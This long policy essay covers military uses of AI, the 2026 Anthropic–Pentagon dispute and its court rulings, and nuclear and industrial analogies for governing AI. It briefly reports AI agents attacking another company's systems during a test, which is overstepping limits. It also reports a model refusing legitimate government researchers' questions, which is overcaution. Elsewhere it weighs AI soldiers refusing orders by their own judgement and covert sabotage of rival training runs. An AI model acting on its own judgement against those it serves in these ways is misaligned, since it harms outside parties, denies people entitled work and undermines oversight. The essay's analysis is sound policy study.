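In an essay published on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University argue that artificial general intelligence would do more than improve existing weapons, partly because they expect it to speed up science. They doubt that it could deter enemies as nuclear weapons do. To be frightening enough, it would need authority to fire by itself, and they question whether anyone should give a machine that power.

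Rong and Hu mostly compare AI with people. They say that "human nature", by which they mean judgement formed by culture, history and values, decides wars, and that machines cannot fully reproduce it. They add that theory isn't enough, because war is a practical skill. They want AI to serve as a tool or partner under human control. The essay is evidence that senior Chinese officers were thinking about these risks, but it does not establish what the government intends.

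Rong and Hu expect fast swarms to favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, whereas Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross ground watched by sensors and drones. The war in Ukraine has so far supported Fearon's view of land warfare. It is weaker evidence about a first strike on satellites or computer networks, which does not require crossing ground.

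### Soldiers who can refuse

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI workers to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in armies, governments and private companies within 20 years, which is why their obedience worries him so much. Aschenbrenner likewise fears that dictators could rule through perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police without risking a coup or an uprising.

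Patel gives two examples of people who prevented a disaster by not following orders. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. In 1989 East German border guards let crowds through the Berlin Wall instead of shooting them.

Both stories are a little less simple than Patel's versions. Petrov, by his own account, telephoned his superiors to report a malfunction, whereas Patel says he refused to alert them. The guards in Berlin had no order to fire on the crowd that night. A government spokesman had mistakenly announced that the border was open, nobody gave the guards clear instructions, and the officer in charge at one crossing eventually opened the gate. In each case a man used his judgement after the system around him had failed. A machine might be able to do that too, but instructing it to obey would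 not make it do so.

In the Soviet coup of August 1991, a clearer example of refusal, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. But refusal often fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and the army went in under other commanders and killed at least hundreds of people. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to find another general.

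Patel therefore asks whom an AI should obey: its user, the company that made it, the law or its own sense of right and wrong. He likes Amodei's idea that companies should give their models different written principles and let users choose between them. This works better for private customers than for armies, where the user is the government and can choose the most obedient model. Partly for this reason, Patel wants laws to limit the state's own use of AI.

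Armies have a serious objection to any force that might refuse orders. Patel himself says he would probably have turned down the contract behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because an army cannot let a private company switch off something it needs in a war. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the Starlink satellite service if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war. Officers might worry even more about a model with its own conscience, since they could not resolve its refusal by renegotiating a contract.

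When one soldier refuses an order, a commander can send another, but copies of one model share its mistakes and would probably all refuse. An enemy might learn to trigger such a refusal by making a legitimate attack look like a crime. Obedient copies are also a danger, because if one acted on a false alarm like Petrov's, the rest probably would too. An army could reduce both dangers by using several unrelated models and keeping people in a few posts, such as nuclear warning, though it would have to give up some of AI's speed.

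## Who decides how a government uses AI: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept two limits, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Much of the argument that followed was about whether an advanced AI company is more like a private bomb-maker or an ordinary manufacturer.

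### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding that it should.

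These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its own AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them.

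On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude.

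The negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in a message about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. One implied that an enemy might have tampered with Claude and that the military should therefore remove it, while the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the country could not do without it. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

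The main power Hegseth could have used under the act lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them first. This is industrial policy for an emergency, and it suits steel well, because the government wants the same steel as other customers, only sooner. It suits the dispute over Claude less well, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

Federal rules normally let a company reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since every military customer had accepted them. The government could have replied that the exception is meant for matters such as price and payment, or that national defence overrides it. Hegseth never used the act against Anthropic, so no court had to choose between these readings.

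A priority order would also have been less useful if Claude itself refused a task. Engineers would have to remove the trained refusal, and an order to create a new product is harder to enforce than an order to deliver an existing one.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this language means covert attacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not an attack.

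By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and that no law supported Hegseth's order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

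The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend that designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

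| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but it thought the 2018 act did not require one. The defence secretary needed only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail during an operation. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

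Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. She also describes an Anthropic executive who questioned how the military was using Claude in one operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

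The two courts also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model already in service. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But according to the evidence before Lin, a new Claude model has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it before use. If that is right, Anthropic could interfere only before delivery, when the Pentagon can still reject the model.

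Two of the appeal judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had stressed at the hearing in May that AI is unpredictable, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason for a military to be careful with any AI model, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic while admitting its competitors to classified systems.

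On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former security officials supported Anthropic and complained that Hegseth announced his decision before assembling the reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that companies will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

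On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing because it saw no broad legal question in the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it declines to. No decision on the petition had appeared by 3 December.

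Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which appears to be a reposted article, quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account, though Michael may have had other terms in mind. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The government had therefore not come close to destroying the company, though since March Lin's orders had protected it from the most damaging measures.

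### If a private company built the bomb

In January 2026 Amodei likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wanted stricter export controls. The analyst Ben Thompson used the same comparison against him after the designation. Gruber (2026) quotes the central passage, which amounts to this:

- If a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have an incentive to destroy it.
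- The reason is that such weapons limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it cannot bomb North Korea.
- AI is on course to be at least as powerful, as Amodei himself says, and Anthropic is trying to dictate terms.
- So either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

Thompson does better than most people who argue from analogy, because he states in his second line which property matters. Pointing out that AI has thousands of peaceful uses doesn't answer him, since a general-purpose technology could also give its owner enough power to defy a state.

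The third line of argument is weaker. Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the American military, so his conclusion is about a future Anthropic, not the one the government acted against. He also infers a government's only choices from what it would have an incentive to do. States have often had an incentive to crush a rival source of power, but courts and legislatures exist partly to stop them from acting on it.

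A company with a nuclear arsenal could threaten to use it or withhold it in a crisis, but Anthropic could not recall the model it had given the Pentagon. Its leverage was over the next model, which matters because old models lose value quickly. Michael cites a December 2025 meeting as evidence that Anthropic claimed more control. He says its leaders wanted the Pentagon to phone them in real time for any exception to the two limits. If Anthropic insisted on that, officers had good reason to object. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

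Gruber reads Thompson as defending elected leaders against rule by corporations. He quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who read the same passage as "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber also raises a possibility missing from both readings, that Congress could decide by forbidding autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Amodei and Hegseth would then not have to settle the question in a contract.

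Amodei can apply the nuclear comparison to China and reject it in the United States without contradicting himself. His case for export controls requires only that advanced AI would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state, but the case for government ownership needs further reasons. The United States had such reasons for the bomb, which had no civilian customers and depended on a scarce material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made that material government property. Private contractors still build American warheads, but they work in government plants and have no say over how the warheads are used.

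His comparison has nevertheless given his opponents an argument, because the more dangerous a company says its product will be, the stranger it seems for the company to keep a say over how the military uses it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has asked the appeals court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats posed by frontier AI.

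The title of Andreessen Horowitz's essay, *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, suggests a comparison with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government took away his security clearance in 1954. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Department annulled that decision because the process had been unfair. His case resembles Anthropic's in that officials treated disagreement as a security risk. Unlike Anthropic, however, Oppenheimer did not own the technology he helped create, so he could not have set conditions on its use.

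### Other suppliers

Dwarkesh Patel replies to Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, arguing that Anthropic has no monopoly. The government could sign a voluntary contract with one of about half a dozen competitors, so it has very little reason to override one company's property rights. He would think differently about a sole supplier with an insurmountable lead, but he expects there to be many competitive companies.

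Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors supports Patel, and so do the Pentagon's later deals. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. If these eight companies can do the work, Anthropic's refusal inconveniences the Pentagon but doesn't stop it.

But the government still wanted Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says that after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. A military that has built its procedures around one model needs time to replace it, and a new model may be able to do things that no competitor can match for a few months.

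Patel's reply therefore depends on how long the Pentagon has to switch, as well as on the number of companies. Over a year or two, the Pentagon had real alternatives. During a war that began before it could switch, it might have had none for some tasks. This is a good argument for keeping several suppliers ready, but a much weaker one for barring Anthropic from supplying anyone else.

Supporters of the Pentagon accept part of this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying something essential while keeping control over lawful military uses of it (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so both sides could have parted without a designation.

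### What the law already allows

Competition also limits what Anthropic's refusal can achieve. If one company will not help with mass surveillance, another may, and Patel expects open models to be good enough for this within a year or so. He estimates that having AI watch all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes a model checks one picture from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of data a model reads) per picture and 10 cents per million tokens. If prices fall tenfold a year, the annual cost would be $300 million two years later.

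The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the pictures, many of which belong to shops and households. It also assumes that a cheap model would detect what matters. Even so, it explains why the phrase "all lawful uses" was so contentious. The law has allowed a lot of data collection partly because no agency had enough staff to examine everything.

Patel overstates the law when he says that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks, telephone companies or email providers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for long records of a phone's location, but agencies can buy many kinds of personal data without one. Patel also recalls that the government once used a law about records "relevant" to an investigation to collect the telephone records of nearly everyone in the country. A contract that permits any lawful use lets the buyer's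 own lawyers decide what is lawful, at least until a court disagrees.

Patel wants the law to limit the government's own use of AI. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's contract bound it only when it used Claude.

### Can one support regulation and oppose the designation?

Anthropic has long asked for AI regulation, and has suggested in its safety plans that rules for the most advanced models may need to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. Its complaint about the government is compatible with that position, though some people see it as hypocritical. A regulator applies published standards to every company and hears objections before imposing a penalty. Hegseth singled out one company during a contract negotiation, and Lin found that he had neither given it prior notice nor seriously considered milder measures.

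Patel's better objection is that officials can misuse regulation too. A government could call a model's criticism of tariffs "mass persuasion", or its refusal to help with surveillance an "autonomy risk". The September ruling gives this fear some support. Congress passed the 2018 act when it was worried about foreign equipment, particularly from China's Huawei. Eight years later the Pentagon used it against an American company that had argued over contract terms, and two of three judges thought the act's wording was broad enough to allow this.

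This is a reason to draft AI laws narrowly and give companies a quick route to court, but not a strong reason to have no such laws, because the government put heavy pressure on Anthropic without any statute written for AI. Patel lists other means of pressure the government already has, including permits for power stations, competition law and its contracts with the cloud companies Anthropic relies on.

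### Taking over the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts a government takeover that would go much further. He finds it absurd that anyone would leave a start-up in charge of superintelligence, and asks readers to "imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He expects officials to want a proper chain of command, security against Chinese spies and control over a decisive weapon. He thinks this could happen without outright nationalisation, with the companies joining more or less voluntarily through a joint venture or contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin.

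Patel agrees that leaving superintelligence to private companies is alarming, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. The events of 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's forecast only loosely. As he expected, the government claimed authority over military uses of AI, but it pushed a leading developer out of its systems, whereas his plan would have brought the company's researchers in.

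A president who wanted to seize an AI company would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, even though American troops were fighting in Korea. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no statute authorised the seizure, and that a commander-in-chief may not take private property to keep production going during a labour dispute. In 1947, Congress had considered authorising such seizures and decided against it.

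Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. On this scale, a priority order that stays within the Defense Production Act is fairly secure legally, but seizing a developer's data centres and model weights is not. In 1952 the act also allowed the government to requisition property, a power Truman's lawyers had considered too slow to use, but Congress let it lapse the following year.

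The steel case restrains only presidents acting alone, so Congress could still pass a law to nationalise an AI company. The Constitution would require fair compensation, which at Anthropic's November valuation would exceed what the United States spends on defence in a year. The case also gives little protection to a company that the government merely stops buying from. Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process, but she rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

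If companies signed contracts voluntarily, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government would avoid most of these obstacles, because there would be no seizure to challenge. A company might sign partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

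## What rules each comparison recommends

The judges in the Anthropic case had to work with procurement laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Proposals for AI-specific rules mostly adapt arms control, the regulation of ordinary industries, or the laws that govern how people behave at work.

### Inspectors

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international regulator on that scale.

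A state first declares its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declaration by taking measurements, sealing containers and installing cameras. If they find a discrepancy, the agency can request a special inspection of other sites. If the state refuses, the agency can only report it to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

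*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adapts this system to compute. Operators would file regular reports on their computing and face closer scrutiny if the computing didn't match the declared work, a report didn't arrive, a credible outsider reported a forbidden use, or a training run exceeded an agreed size. The paper also cites Robinson's proposal that the United States and China set up such an agency by 2028, but concedes that enforcement is difficult when governments are on bad terms.

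Inspectors could probably find the large data centres, but the rules they enforce might soon be out of date. According to some of the studies in Hatz's review, AI develops faster than institutions can respond. The IAEA opened in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and most frontier models are useful for less time than that.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty under which governments would stop anyone from building superintelligence. It suggests settling many details outside the main text, as each country did when it negotiated its own inspection arrangements with the IAEA. Such a ban would need stricter inspection than a reporting system would, because a single hidden project could defeat it.

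### Licences before training

A licensing system would do a similar job within one country. Before starting a very large training run, a company would have to show a regulator that certain risks would stay below set limits. Studies in Hatz's review recommend that the regulator keep monitoring the model during development, testing and use. Some propose letting private auditors check a company's management and security but having a public body test the model for dangerous abilities.

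A regulator can predict much less about a model from its training plan than an engineer can about a reactor from its drawings, because even the model's developer doesn't know exactly what it will be able to do. The regulator would therefore probably have to grant permission in stages and test the model several times during training.

The regulator would also have to decide which training runs need a licence. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same ability will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years and about 1.2 × 10^24 in four. If the threshold stays at 10^26, developers will soon be able to train dangerous models without a licence. If the regulator cuts the threshold by two-thirds every year, it will eventually have to license many small companies. Licences can therefore slow the arrival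 of a new ability, but they can't keep it from spreading for long.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was much more ambitious than inspection. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

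The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the existing weapons destroyed first and objected to losing its veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* follows the dispute through the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the UN's atomic energy commission in 1952. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

Stalin already had a bomb programme and good spies, so he might have refused even a fairer offer. But the plan's order of steps made it easy to refuse, because Soviet officials would have had to admit inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Hatz adds that secrecy and American domestic politics weakened support for the plan.

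The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required far less of the states that had the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought costs might then fall by a factor of two to five and many more countries would follow. Because of this prospect, the United States and the Soviet Union became tacit partners and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965.

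Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. In return for civilian nuclear technology, the others promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspection. Of McNamara's eight, four eventually built weapons. The treaty was not the only restraint, since American pressure and protection also kept some countries from building them.

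Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the later treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The RAND researchers infer that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

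This is a serious problem for any plan that asks China to stop while American companies are ahead. But smaller agreements are still possible on dangers that both governments already recognise, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Ambitious plans may also be taken seriously after a shock. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

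AI has no clear technical line between peaceful and dangerous systems, but governments had to negotiate that line for nuclear technology too, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty even allowed for peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, and India called its 1974 test peaceful. Governments could also agree on a line for AI, though they would still need a way to check who had crossed it.

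### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes a bargain broadly similar to the 1968 treaty. It is named after "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. Even a country that cared little about safety would therefore have a reason to accept the rules.

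Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water, though both countries had meant their help to be peaceful. A club for AI could reduce this risk by letting members use computers in its own data centres, where it could cut off anyone who broke the rules. But a member that depended on this access might reasonably worry that the club would cut it off for some other reason. Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide between them and everyone else.

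Enforcing the restrictions requires knowing where the chips are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers of advanced chips obtain a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and stop working if it was in the wrong country.

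These measures would make smuggling harder, and the chips could still do ordinary work. The club would lose its leverage over a country that learned to make good enough chips itself, which China is trying hard to do.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties need the threat of force to hold. They think governments will deter one another, because no state could safely let a rival build a superintelligence that might dominate it or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

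"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks the possible attacks on an AI developer from least to most severe. A government would start by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It could then secretly corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often. The developer might not notice, because training often goes wrong anyway. More serious steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

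To keep such a contest from becoming a war, each government would state in advance which steps it was prepared to take. Data centres would be located far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The threat of sabotage would give a government a reason to admit inspectors, who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The inspectors might be AI systems that reported only whether a project broke the rules.

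Nuclear deterrence depended on retaliation after an attack that everybody could see. With AI, a government would have to strike first, based on intelligence about what a training run might produce. That intelligence could easily be wrong, and the data centre it strikes may also serve hospitals and banks.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. If each attack has a 70 per cent chance of ruining a training run and the developer can make four independent attempts, the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent. The attacker would have to keep succeeding while the developer repaired the weaknesses that earlier attacks had exploited.

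*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticised the idea with two RAND colleagues, says the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. That may underrate quiet sabotage, which needs no missiles. But quiet sabotage is a poor deterrent, since a government that doesn't know what its rival can do has little reason to hold back. The theory is most convincing as a warning about how rivals might react to an American or Chinese project that openly aimed at dominance.

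### Rules for particular uses

People who compare AI with industry see little need for a single AI regulator. Separate laws cover toasters, pacemakers and electric fences, but no agency decides what people may do with electricity as a whole. Horowitz and Kahn point out that governments already have rules for consumer products, bank loans and weapons tests, and they want the bodies responsible for those rules to update them.

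An end-use rule applies to what somebody does, whatever tool they use. An American bank that refuses someone a loan has to give its reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. A bank that can't explain its model's decisions therefore can't lawfully use the model to decide on loans, though it can still use it to write letters.

Horowitz and Kahn name several organisations as models, which work in different ways. The Food and Drug Administration judges a medical product for a stated purpose, so software that looks for tumours in scans may need approval before sale, while the general model underneath it does not. This is stricter than waiting to act until someone is hurt, but it covers only medicine.

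In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and national authorities certify aircraft and license pilots. The organization can't ground an aircraft, but a country can refuse flights from countries with poor safety checks. Governments could similarly require foreign AI products to meet a common standard before local companies could use them, though they would struggle to stop people from downloading models.

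The International Telecommunication Union helps governments share out radio frequencies. Governments mostly follow its rules because a transmitter on the wrong frequency can interfere with their own signals too. An AI developer that skips safety tests, however, saves time, and much of the resulting harm may fall on other people. The union's record is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on technical standards, but weaker evidence that they will keep to standards when they can gain by breaking them.

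### When a rule on use comes too late

End-use rules work well for bank loans because the bank is easy to find and a court can correct a wrong decision afterwards. They work much less well if a model can do serious harm within hours of its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the system. Breaking into another company's computers was already illegal, so another law against it would have added little.

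Supporters of end-use rules can reply that a rule can apply before the harm occurs, at a step an attacker still has to take after consulting the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues mention companies that make DNA to order and screen requests for the genes of known pathogens. A terrorist with an excellent AI adviser would still need the DNA, so this check could work even if anyone could download the model.

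Hacking has few such steps, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Rules on use are therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the law has to regulate the model at an earlier stage or help potential victims fix their software in time.

### Rules for people

Governments let people learn almost any skill but hold them responsible for how they use it. They also require some people to pass an examination or a background check before using their skills. If AI is like a supply of skilled workers, similar rules might apply to models, but each rule would work differently because models can be copied.

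Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is the most familiar of these rules. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, which gives them a reason to choose and supervise staff carefully. A court could apply much the same rule to a company's AI agents. A model has no savings and a fine wouldn't deter it, so its developer or the company using it would have to pay.

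A company can't pay more than it owns, however. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the risk, although society would benefit from it spending up to $1 billion.

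Hatz, drawing on Trout, finds a partial remedy in the law on nuclear accidents, which limits the total that a plant's operator must pay and requires insurance or a government guarantee. But insurance doesn't help much with open-weight models. Someone who downloads one may have no insurance and no money, and if they have retrained it, the original developer can argue that the harm was not its fault.

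A professional licence would have one advantage over liability, because it would be required before any harm occurs. A regulator could give a medical model hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than a doctor answers in an examination. But a model can change more quickly after its test than a doctor can. A developer may update it every few weeks, and a user can train it further, so the regulator would have to decide how large a change requires a new test.

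Because copies share their mistakes, the number of errors also becomes less predictable. If 10,000 doctors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a certain drug, about 100 of them will get it wrong. If 10,000 copies of one model do the work instead, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will get it wrong; otherwise none will. The average number of errors is 100 in both cases, but if the model is wrong there will be a hundred times that many. A licence for a widely used model should therefore require a lower error rate than a doctor's licence does.

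If a doctor loses a licence, only that doctor stops work, but a regulator could stop every copy of a model on a company's servers at once. It could not stop downloaded copies, and a reactor-style licence has the same limit.

Security vetting also applies only in part to AI. Officials check a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct because these may show whether someone is likely to betray secrets. A model has no such history, and a test may not reveal how it will behave elsewhere. Vetting the people around the model makes more sense. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people with access to research on biological weapons undergo strict vetting and continued monitoring. A developer could apply the same checks to staff who can copy the model's weights.

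Finally, an AI agent could have a duty to obey the law. Hendrycks and colleagues want legal frameworks that set basic limits on agents in the spirit of existing law. Developers would have to train this duty into a model, because it can't be imprisoned for obeying a plainly unlawful order as a soldier can. This could work for a service that a company controls, provided somebody checks that the model follows the duty, but users of a model with open weights could remove the training.

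### The rules of 2026

Governments and companies have rarely followed one comparison throughout. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) gives a good reason for mixing them. Vermeer thinks a broad international system like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to obtain and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI with minimal risks could have rules like those for the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests rules like those for genetic engineering, where committees at research institutions review many experiments.

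An ability can also move between these groups as open models catch up with the frontier. A government that regulates AI only by controlling access would then need other rules for that ability.

The table shows where the main measures of 2026 resemble each kind of rule.

| Measure | Like nuclear control | Like industrial regulation | Like rules for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Stricter duties above a compute threshold | Risk management from product-safety law | None |
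| Illinois's audit law | None | Company audits | None |
| White House accord | Checks for biological, chemical and cyber dangers | Outside audits and a board committee | None |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Inspectors on site | Examiners inside large banks | Observing how a model behaves at work |
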